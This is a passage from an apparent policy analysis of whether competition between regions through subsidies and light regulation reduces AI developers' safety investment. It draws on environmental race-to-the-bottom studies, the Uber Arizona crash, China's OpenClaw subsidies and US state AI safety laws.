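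The actual effects are likely to be smaller for large developers. Chips are only part of the cost of compute, and losing an exemption adds about 7% to the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent their compute, so the saving may not reach them. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the tax relief for data centres therefore goes to computing unrelated to building the most advanced models. Some subsidies are lump sums, which don't lower the price of additional compute.

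These savings are also small compared with the industry's growth. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows by 9.56% in 24 days, so losing a Louisiana-style exemption on all of its compute would set the company back by less than a month.

If chip factories are already at full capacity, tax breaks in many regions may not increase the total amount of compute. Companies would use the savings to bid against each other for the same chips, and chipmakers would raise their prices. A single region could still attract a larger share of the chips, but developers as a group would have no more compute for safety or anything else.

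How developers divide their compute looks more important than its price. If Anthropic moved one percentage point of its research compute from other work to safety, safety's share would rise from 6% to 7%, an increase of a sixth. This shift would add more safety compute than the Louisiana exemption would if the shares stayed the same, and it would leave less compute for making models more capable.

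A small increase in risk can matter if the disaster is bad enough. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a fall in the chance of avoiding it from 90% to 89.8% adds $2 billion in expected losses, close to what Georgia expected to lose in a year from its exemption. But the 90% is only an illustration, and if θ is below the threshold, the same tax break would reduce the risk instead.

Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its compute figures. A few more years of them could show whether the share used for safety rises or falls as its total compute grows. They probably couldn't show the effect of any one region's tax break, because a saving of 7% or 10% would be too small to detect in a budget that quadruples every year.

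## Do regions relax oversight to win AI firms?

Regions adjust their pollution rules in response to one another, and some relax them. Researchers have studied this for decades, but the evidence about AI comes from a few cases. Arizona welcomed Uber's driverless test cars with almost no rules, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian. In China, several districts offered subsidies for an AI agent while national agencies warned about its security. Both cases show directly how regions treat AI firms, but neither shows a region giving up a safety rule to attract a developer and the developer spending less on safety as a result.

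### Testing for a race to the bottom

Falling standards in every state would not prove a race to the bottom, because a recession could affect all of them in the same way. Researchers test instead whether a state's strictness depends on that of the states it competes with. In simplified form, they estimate

s = ρ × c + other influences

where s is how strict a state is, c is the average strictness of its competitors, and ρ is how closely it follows them. If ρ is 0.5, a state relaxes its rules by half a point when its competitors relax theirs by one point. If ρ is 0, it ignores them.

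A positive ρ is consistent with a race in either direction, since a state that loosens oversight when its competitors do may also tighten it when they do. Some researchers therefore estimate ρ separately for states that are stricter than their competitors and for states that are laxer. In a race to the bottom, only the stricter states respond to their competitors, by loosening oversight, whereas in a race to the top only the laxer states respond, by tightening it.

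Millimet's (2013) survey *Environmental Federalism* points out that states may follow each other for reasons other than competition for firms. Pollution from a neighbouring state may change which rules make sense at home. Voters may also judge their officials against those in neighbouring states, which economists call yardstick competition. Either would produce a positive ρ, so the equation alone can't show that states are trying to attract investment.

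### Up, down or both ways

Fredriksson and Millimet's 2002 study found that states follow strict neighbours but not lax ones, which fits a race to the top. They measured strictness by dividing what manufacturers in each of 48 states spent on pollution control by what they would be expected to spend given the state's mix of industries. Without that adjustment, a state full of chemical plants would look strict because those plants have a lot to clean up. States followed their immediate neighbours within about two years and more distant states within about five. Fredriksson and Millimet also looked for a "California effect", in which other states follow California more closely than any other state, and did not find one.

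Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found in surface mining the pattern that a race to the bottom would produce. The study covered the 23 states that enforced the federal mining rules themselves, from 1987 to 1999, and counted the violations and stop-work orders each state issued per mine. States that enforced the rules more strictly than their competitors moved toward their competitors' level, while states with stricter competitors did not respond. Mining is an odd industry in which to find this pattern, because a company can't move a deposit and can only choose which one to open next.

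Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used data on inspections and penalties from 1985 to 2000 to examine how states enforced three federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. According to Millimet's survey, a state increased its enforcement by 5 to 15% when neighbouring states increased theirs by 10%. States followed their competitors in both tightening and relaxing enforcement, even when this should have made them less attractive to investors.

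These percentages affect how far a race could go. Suppose each of two states responds to the other's change in enforcement with a change half as large. If the first cuts enforcement by 10%, the second cuts by 5%, the first then cuts by another 2.5%, and so on. The cuts shrink each round and eventually total about 13% in the first state and 7% in the second. If each state matched or exceeded the other's cuts, the equation would set no limit on the total. Konisky's range includes both possibilities, and the same arithmetic applies to increases in enforcement.

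The three studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Firms' spending on pollution control depends on the written rules, enforcement and the technology available, while inspections and penalties are actions that officials take. Fredriksson and Millimet's result could be correct for spending and Woods's for inspections and penalties, at least in mining.

Another explanation is that some states are more vulnerable to competition than others. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, tested whether states followed their competitors more closely if their economies were small, slow-growing, heavily polluting or made up of industries that could easily move. He found modest evidence that size mattered and little evidence that the other traits did. In several tests, the only states that responded at all were those that should,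 in theory, be least vulnerable. This counts against assuming that regions will relax their rules just because AI firms are mobile.

Fredriksson and two colleagues found in 2004 that a state's environmental rules, taxes and public spending each respond to all three policies in neighbouring states. A region whose neighbour relaxes a rule might therefore cut a tax rather than relax its own rule.

### Enforcement and written law

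None of these studies measures enforcement and written law on the same scale, so they can't show which changes more. In US pollution control, there is good reason to expect enforcement to change more. Federal law sets a minimum that state law can't go below, but a state agency can inspect less often or impose smaller fines without asking its legislature.

Competition can also affect legislation. Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, used the timing and breadth of these laws to test whether competition helped them spread, and found that it did. States responded to the policies of their immediate neighbours and to costs in a wider group of states with similar economies. This is more recent support for a race to the bottom.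 The effects may also last longer than those of a cut in inspections, which an agency can reverse the next year, because a no-more-stringent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it. West Virginia's ban on local limits on data centres works in much the same way, but it restricts local governments rather than state agencies.

In a 1998 survey on air pollution, 11 of the 38 states that responded had a stricter standard than the federal one for at least one major pollutant. Oates considered most of these differences minor. He attributed this to the strictness of the federal standards, which left states little reason to go further, rather than to a race to the bottom.

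Pollution studies are an imperfect guide to AI because they measure how states behave when a national minimum limits how far they can relax their rules. A region that regulates AI models without such a minimum could relax its rules further, or have no rules.

### What officials say about competition

Surveys of officials come closer to measuring motives. In 1996 the legal scholar Kirsten Engel asked 80 state environmental regulators and found that the possibility of firms moving or building elsewhere affected policy in some way in most states. In 2005 Konisky surveyed 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. More than 60% of those who replied said that other states' actions influenced their own state's.

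Almost 60% of the managers said concern about the effect on industry had been a fairly or very important reason for opposing or discouraging a stricter standard. More than 25% said the same about a decision to allow more pollution, or to argue for allowing it. Managers may not remember their reasons accurately, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject. But if the answers are roughly right, competition prevents new rules more often than it loosens existing ones. Studies of inspections and fines would miss most of the effect on new rules. That effect would also be the more likely one in AI, because most regions have few existing rules to loosen.

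More than 70% of the managers thought environmental rules were fairly or very important to where firms locate, though they ranked these rules below labour, transport, taxes and access to customers or raw materials. They were partly right to worry. Early studies found that pollution rules had little effect on where firms built, but later studies with better data usually found a clear effect in polluting industries. US counties that fail a federal air quality standard must regulate more strictly, and Becker and Henderson found that this reduced the number of new plants in four polluting industries by 26 to 45%. Millimet and Roy found that states with stricter rules attracted less foreign investment in chemicals, but no less in manufacturing as a whole.

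Firms seem to avoid strict rules when the rules are expensive to follow. This applies more to a chemical plant than to an AI developer facing a testing rule, unless the rule delays a model's release.

### When the harm falls on other states

Studies of pollution that crosses borders are a better guide to model safety than studies of pollution in general, and they are more worrying.

Millimet describes a study by Hilary Sigman that used data from 501 river monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995, when the federal government was handing control of its water pollution programme to individual states. After a state took control, water quality just downstream, in the next state, fell by 4%. In rivers that form a border between two states, it fell by 6% if at least one of them had taken control. Gray and Shadbegian studied 409 pulp and paper mills and found that mills cut their sulphur emissions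 when this would benefit people nearby. Benefits to people in other states had only a third as much influence.

That fraction would change the host's decision in the earlier game between two regions, where the host relaxes the rule because it bears only 5 of the total harm of 60. If it gave outsiders a third of the weight it gives its own residents, it would count the harm as about 23 and would rather pay the firm 20 to accept strict oversight. The mills also faced federal rules, so a state acting alone may give outsiders less than a third. But a region may not have to care much about outsiders for its decision to change.

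Banzhaf and Chupp estimated the harm from this neglect by simulating the US electricity industry. A single national policy on sulphur and nitrogen pollution left the country only 0.2% worse off than it would be under an ideal policy tailored to each state. Letting each state pursue its own interest, despite the harm to other states, left the country 31.5% worse off.

Konisky and Woods examined about 6,400 facilities covered by the Clean Water Act and found no sign that states enforced it less strictly at those whose waste was likely to flow into another state. This is hard to reconcile with Sigman's finding of dirtier rivers. States may neglect their neighbours when they write discharge permits but enforce those permits evenly.

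### Chinese cities

China has a similar pattern with a different cause. *Strategic Interactions in Environmental Regulation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied 260 cities from 2003 to 2016. The national government writes most environmental rules and leaves cities to carry them out. Cities tended to enforce the rules less strictly when neighbouring cities did. This happened in the east and west of the country but not in the centre, and the effect was stronger when a city's Communist Party secretary was new or relatively young.

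Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to local governments raising and spending much of their own money, which gives them a reason to attract capital. The link with party secretaries suggests that career incentives also matter. Cities copied each other less once the national government gave environmental results more weight in judging officials. A study of Chinese rivers by Kahn and colleagues shows that officials respond to the specific measures used to judge them. From 2005, the national government tied promotions to one measure of river pollution. That measure improved, especially at borders between local jurisdictions, where officials previously had little reason to clean up. Other pollutants, which did not count toward promotion, did not improve.

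### Uber's move to Arizona

California adopted its first rules on testing driverless cars in 2014 and requires companies to get a permit. Uber began testing in San Francisco without one, and in December 2016 the state revoked the registrations of 16 of its cars. Arizona's governor publicly invited Uber to test in his state instead, and the company moved the cars there. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix.

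Arizona already allowed testing, so it did not have to relax anything to attract the cars. The governor had permitted testing by executive order in August 2015, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The order required that someone be able to direct the car if necessary, from inside it or remotely, but companies did not have to apply to the state or explain how they would keep people safe. The order may have been meant to attract companies like Uber, but it came 16 months before the dispute in California.

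The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its staff to watch for them. As a result, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

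Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency brakes during tests because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Uber's software waited one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking hard at false alarms. If it was then too late to prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to do that, but she was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

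### Uber's safety culture

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and blamed both on an inadequate safety culture.

Uber's driverless car division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in it. The division applied its drug-testing policy only occasionally, and did not test the operator even after the fatal crash. Cameras inside the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine.

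Uber's clearest cut in safety investment came in September and October 2017. Until then, each test car had carried one person to watch the road and another to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it installed a tablet that made recording easier. The company told NTSB that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. But the second person could also notice hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. Anyone working alone had to look away from the road to use the tablet, however rarely. Decisions to cut safety staffing in order to test faster matter for model safety too.

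The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and that experts review the plan before the state allows tests.

### Did Arizona's rules cause Uber's failings?

Arizona's rules applied to every developer that tested there, including Waymo, Google's sister company, so light rules alone can't explain why Uber dropped its second operator or didn't watch its videos. A better test would compare how other developers in Arizona staffed and supervised their cars at the time.

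Most of the failings also began within Uber. The company ran its driverless car division from Pittsburgh, where operators usually spent their first two weeks of training, and the division had no safety department at any site. Pennsylvania had no guidance on testing before the crash either, so Uber already faced light oversight there.

The crash might still have happened if Uber had stayed in California. According to NTSB's 2019 description, the state's permit required developers to train their operators, test in controlled conditions first and report crashes, and it required operators to watch the road. Uber already trained its operators for three weeks and banned phones, and NTSB mentions no requirement for two people in the car. Arizona had no application process, but California could ask for more information before approving a permit, and a careful official might have asked how Uber checked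 that its operators were paying attention.

The more persuasive argument against Arizona is that a better rule could have addressed Uber's decision to remove the second operator, which made the car less safe. Pennsylvania published testing guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it. A developer that wants a permit to test above 25 miles per hour must have two people in the front seats or give a single operator enhanced training. The speed limit where the woman died was 45 miles per hour. If Arizona had adopted this rule before the autumn of 2017, Uber would have had to keep the second operator or give the remaining one enhanced training.

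Arizona's light oversight probably allowed Uber to cut safety investment, but it did not make the company want to. Competition between the states affected where Uber tested its cars. There is no evidence that Arizona weakened a rule to attract the cars, or that Uber dropped the second operator from them because of the move.

### After the crash

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and did not resume them until December 2018, nine months later. Its cars then drove on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each had two people on board, although Pennsylvania did not require this at that speed. Uber created a safety department, hired people experienced in safety management and installed cameras that sound an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its radar so that Volvo's emergency brakes could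 stay on. Uber could have made that change before the death but had not spent the engineering time on it.

Arizona did less. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and in October 2018 ordered the creation of an institute to research driverless cars and advise on policy. On March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the state had ordered companies to confirm in writing that cars with nobody inside met some basic requirements. It had no process for checking these statements, and it did not require written confirmation for cars with an operator, such as Uber's. By November 2019 Arizona had not changed its requirements for cars with an operator, so other developers could test there as Uber had.

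California's stricter rules did not drive the industry away. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car. Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing there applied, and all had to supply more information before they got it. State officials told the NTSB that the permit was an incentive in itself because it served as a stamp of approval. This somewhat supports the earlier idea that developers value a region's approval. It doesn't show that any of them chose Pennsylvania for that reason, and the number of permits in California doesn't show how much testing moved elsewhere.

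Strict rules can also backfire. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report how often their software hands control to a person or a person takes over. Critics argue that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software stay in control in more dangerous situations. The NTSB cautioned that nobody had thoroughly studied whether state rules make testing safer.

### The OpenClaw subsidies

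OpenClaw is a free, open-source framework for AI agents, created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It can operate a person's computer and finish tasks while they are away. This requires extensive control over the device, which has raised privacy and security concerns.

In March 2026 OpenClaw became very popular in China, and local governments began offering money to firms that used it or built on it. The figures for Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, and for Wuxi come mainly from Zhang's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Those for Hefei and Changshu come from Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments*.

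| Region | Announced | Main offers |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | March 9 | 40% of a firm's project costs, up to 2 million yuan ($290,000) a year; three months of free compute for new one-person companies |
| Wuxi National Hi-Tech District | March 9 | Up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs; up to 1 million yuan for cloud platforms that install OpenClaw free |
| Hefei high-tech zone | By mid-March | Up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for open-source AI projects such as OpenClaw |
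| Changshu | By mid-March | Free installation and training; awards for good applications |

Longgang and Wuxi published their measures as drafts for public comment, so the sums are the maximums the districts proposed, not what firms received. Some of the help started at once. On March 14, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference with Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, whose engineers installed the software free for attendees.

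Nikkei Asia reports that central government agencies had repeatedly warned about OpenClaw's security risks. Neither article mentions a requirement that firms do security work to receive the money. Unless the final terms added one, a firm could get the same subsidy whether or not it did the installation carefully.

Longgang's 40% subsidy would make security cheaper if the district counts it as part of a project, but it would make new features cheaper by the same proportion. The discount would end once the firm's total spending reached 5 million yuan, when the subsidy hits its annual cap. Free installation may increase the risk, because it brings in users who couldn't set the software up themselves and may be less able to judge what they can safely let it do.

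The subsidies probably had little effect on how carefully anyone built OpenClaw itself. Its creator is Austrian, and most of the offers were for firms that install the software or build products with it. Moonshot released its own version in February, before Longgang announced its subsidy, so the subsidy can't have prompted that release. Chinese versions run on Chinese AI models and process data inside the country or on the user's own machine. This should address many of the government's concerns about data security, according to Nikkei Asia, but it would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files.

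It is also unclear how far the districts were competing for firms. Free office space, accommodation and compute are standard ways to attract start-ups. But an official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of the moves were "simply following the trend", and that a government that didn't talk about AI might "appear to lag behind". The official's city was preparing an OpenClaw policy even though the province had little AI industry. A year earlier, local governments had similarly rushed to use DeepSeek's model, and the official's colleagues had since mostly switched to another one.

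This sounds more like yardstick competition, with officials trying to impress their superiors, but it could still be bad for safety. A district that wants lasting businesses has some reason to care whether they will survive a security scandal, but an official who wants to look modern mainly needs to announce something quickly. If national agencies want districts to take their warnings seriously, the study of river pollution suggests that they should make security count toward officials' promotions.

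### From competition to lower safety investment

Competition would reduce safety investment by weakening oversight only if a region relaxed or withheld a rule to win a firm, and the firm then spent less on safety as a result. The pollution studies give the best evidence that regions respond to each other's rules, sometimes by relaxing their own. Their findings differ on whether relaxing or tightening is more common, and they don't show that regions respond the same way with AI rules.

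The Uber case involved competition for a firm, lax oversight and a cut in safety investment, but the causal links between them are weak. Arizona's rules were lax before the competition for Uber's cars, and Uber had its own reasons for the cut. The case also concerns site safety, not model safety. If a state neglected a danger to its own residents, it might care even less about a model that harms people elsewhere.

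In the OpenClaw case, the districts imitated each other and may have been competing for firms. They promoted software that national agencies had warned about, but there is no evidence that they waived any rules. The effect on safety investment is unknown.

Konisky's survey suggests that the missing evidence is most likely to be in rules that regions considered and then dropped. Researchers could compare draft AI rules with the adopted versions, and ask the officials who wrote them whether they changed anything because a developer might leave.

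## Can a developer escape safety rules by moving?

A region has less reason to weaken a safety rule if developers can't escape it by leaving. Developers can't escape most of the main US state laws on advanced AI this way, because the laws apply to a company's models or customers, not its offices. The texts of these laws directly show what developers must do. There is also direct evidence of what some companies did after talk of leaving, but it doesn't show what any of them spent on safety.

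### Location-based and market-based rules

A location-based rule covers only what a firm does inside the region. If a county limits the noise from data centre generators, an operator can avoid the limit by building in the next county. A market-based rule covers any firm that sells or deploys in the region, wherever it is based, so a firm can avoid it only by giving up its customers there.

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $20 million a year, and the developer earns $3 billion a year in profit across the country. If the rule is location-based, the developer gains by moving whenever the move costs less than the rule. If the rule is market-based and the state provides 10% of the profit, the developer would have to stop selling there and lose $300 million a year to avoid it. Leaving the market would save money only if the state provided less than about 0.7% of the profit, so even a state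 that provides 1% could impose the rule.

Firms may also apply a large market's standard everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, after the state's car emissions standards. A carmaker that must build cleaner cars for California may find it cheaper to build all its cars that way than to make two versions. It then has a reason to want other states to adopt the standard, since its rivals would have to meet it too. Fredriksson and Millimet found no sign that states followed California more closely than they followed other states, but firms could meet its standard nationwide even if no other state copied it.

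The effect should be stronger for rules about testing models than for rules about warning users. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if California requires the developer to test it for dangerous abilities, users in Texas benefit too. A rule about warnings is easier to confine to one state, because the developer can show the warning only there.

Market-based rules would change the earlier game between two regions, A and B. In that game, a region with a strict neighbour could raise its payoff from 50 to 95 by relaxing its rule, because the firm moved there to save 20. Now suppose both regions' rules are market-based and the firm sells one model in both. If B is strict, the firm has to spend the 20 wherever it is based, so A still has an even chance of hosting it after relaxing its rule and still expects 50. If both are lax, each expects only 45. Neither region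 gains by being lax, and one strict region is enough to protect people in both regions and elsewhere.

But the firm can still choose its location to reward a lax region. It has to comply either way, so it may lose little by promising its offices to whichever region opposes the rule. If only A relaxes, A gets the full 100 and B gets nothing, so B would have done better to relax too. An exit threat can therefore work against a market-based rule even when leaving wouldn't free the firm from it.

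### What three states require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

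These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. When they release a model, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must normally also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, which can include unreleased models.

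SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum for testing or limit on risk. A developer that promises little can therefore comply cheaply. One that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the law probably adds little to their safety investment. But it makes safety commitments harder to drop quietly, because a developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

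New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, partly because New York's governor insisted on it. She signed the original in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). The law firm describes the final version as more moderate than the original. This could be an example of the California effect or of a strict state relaxing its rule to match a competitor, and the two texts alone aren't enough to tell which.

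The RAISE Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must register with a new state office and pay its costs. The office can add reporting requirements without new legislation. But unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, by contrast, covers AI systems of any size, but it mainly bans private companies from developing or deploying them with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or discriminating unlawfully. A developer that carelessly released a model capable of helping someone build a weapon would probably not break this law.

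The Texas act gives companies some reason to run safety tests, though it doesn't require them. A company isn't liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a problem before suing.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Texas act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Companies of any size that develop or deploy AI systems |
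| **Required link to the state** | None stated | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The company does business in Texas, makes a product Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | None |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues |
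| **Does moving the offices end the duty?** | No | Not while the model is available in New York | Not while the company does business in Texas or Texans use its product |
| **Status in late 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since January 2026 |

California and Texas also limit the AI rules their cities and counties can make. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how these developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Texas act overrides all local rules on the use of AI systems. Cities in those states can still compete with tax breaks, but they have few AI rules they could relax to attract firms.

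### The Texas sandbox

The Texas act also creates a sandbox, in which a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licences it would normally need. The state can extend the period for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived.

The programme eases oversight, but with conditions. A company must explain how it will limit any harm and report every quarter on its system's performance and risks. Officials can recommend removing the company from the programme if the system poses an undue risk to the public. The state can't waive the act's bans on harmful purposes.

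Texas's sandbox could attract a start-up that wants to test an AI product in medicine or finance, where licences matter. It offers much less to a developer that wants to avoid testing its models for catastrophic risks, because Texas has no such requirement to waive and can't waive California's.

### What moving to Texas would change

If a large developer moved its headquarters and all its staff from San Francisco to Austin, California's SB 53 would still apply, because the law's definition of a developer doesn't include the company's location. A court would probably enforce the law only if the company had some connection to California, but any developer with customers in the state has one.

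The US Supreme Court has accepted some state laws that affect businesses in other states. In 2023 it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. California's SB 53 isn't limited to products sold in the state, so a court might treat it differently. New York's law should be easier to defend, since it covers only models with a link to New York.

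Moving could weaken SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are part of California's labour code and may not cover people who work in another state. If a developer in Austin cut its safety testing, it would still have to publish its framework, but its staff might be less willing to report the cuts.

Complying with one of these laws makes it less expensive to comply with the next. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their work on SB 53 for the RAISE Act, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says the two states have largely converged. A developer that left California to avoid SB 53 would soon face nearly the same requirements in New York, so it would have to give up both markets to save much money.

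### The threats over SB 1047

California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, add a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill would also apply to companies based elsewhere.

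Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses. Because of the veto, nobody can know whether companies would have left. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in California.

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down. A large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. Konisky's survey suggested looking for strict rules that a region considered and then replaced with weaker ones, and this case comes close. The exit threat may have caused the change, but the order of events doesn't show that it did, because many people opposed SB 1047 for other reasons, including the one Newsom gave.

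### OpenAI and California's attorney general

*OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure* (Loizos, 2025) describes a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's executives had discussed moving out of California. The company said it had no plans to leave. The dispute was about charity law, not a safety rule. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to restructure its business to suit investors, and the state's attorney general was investigating whether this would violate that law. About $19 billion in funding depended on the outcome.

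Asianet Newsable's later article *OpenAI's Pledge to Stay in California Helped Clear Path* reports instead that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that he would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. But OpenAI had spent months stressing its importance to California's economy, which the article calls a "subtle hint" about the jobs and capital the state could lose. Bonta was ready to sue but decided against it once the company agreed to several terms.

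Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI pledged to remain in the state. The agreement itself, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, but only as far as this is compatible with its nonprofit's mission and its directors' legal duties. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving the headquarters out of the state, but this clause doesn't let him forbid the move.

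The safety terms are stronger. When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

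These terms don't lapse if the headquarters move, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI also answers to Delaware, whose law governs its directors' duties. Delaware's attorney general obtained a right to advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

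The talk of leaving may have led Bonta to settle for less than he would otherwise have demanded, but California still ended up with more oversight of OpenAI's safety decisions than it had before. The state could bargain for this because OpenAI wanted to avoid a lawsuit over its restructuring. It has no similar leverage over a developer that was never a charity.

### Waymo's freeway ban

A company that already has local customers may keep operating in a state after a strict regulator restricts it, as Waymo did in California. On November 11, 2026, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A week later, its cars were still carrying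 passengers on city streets.

The rule covers only California's freeways, but Waymo can't serve passengers in San Francisco from another state. Uber could take its test cars to Arizona in 2016 because it only needed roads to test on. A regulator therefore probably has more power over a company that sells a service in the region than over one that only tests there.

Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. This looks like the California effect, but Waymo may have worried that its cars elsewhere would make the same mistake. The ban concerns site safety, and a few weeks is too short to show whether Waymo will now expand more slowly in California than in other states.

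### The Gulf

The Gulf is a harder test than Texas because a developer that moves there leaves the United States. Abu Dhabi and Dubai are regions within a federation, the United Arab Emirates. Abu Dhabi offers large sites, electricity and money, and its state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI. Dubai competes more for offices and start-ups, and has a campus for AI companies in its financial free zone. Companies in the UAE's free zones pay no corporate tax on qualifying income, but since 2025 the federation has made large multinationals pay at least 15%. Tax relief should therefore attract start-ups more than leading developers.

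In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build the centre and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Microsoft said later that year that its chips in the UAE gave customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In these cases the developers are using computing power in the Gulf, not moving their research there.

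The US government controls the supply of advanced chips through export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, and the same number to Humain, a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements, which are meant to stop unauthorised users from getting or accessing the chips. Such terms could protect a model from theft, but they don't require its developer to test whether it is dangerous.

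Most of a developer's duties under California's SB 53 would still apply if it trained its models elsewhere. A San Francisco company that trained a model in Abu Dhabi would still be the developer, so it would have to publish its framework and report serious incidents. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft, wherever it stores them. Training the model through a small Gulf subsidiary wouldn't put the developer below the $500 million revenue threshold, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. New York's law would also apply if the developer offered the model in that state.

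The harder case is a developer based in the Gulf with no staff, assets or sales in the United States. SB 53's wording might cover it, but California would have little means of enforcing the law. Abu Dhabi already has developers of its own, including the Technology Innovation Institute, which in 2023 released Falcon 180B, a model that anyone can download. Training the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations. That is about 4% of the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so neither law would cover a model of that size even if the institute moved to San Francisco.

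National governments in the region could go further than an emirate. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, which doesn't require the company to move.

### Pressure from Washington

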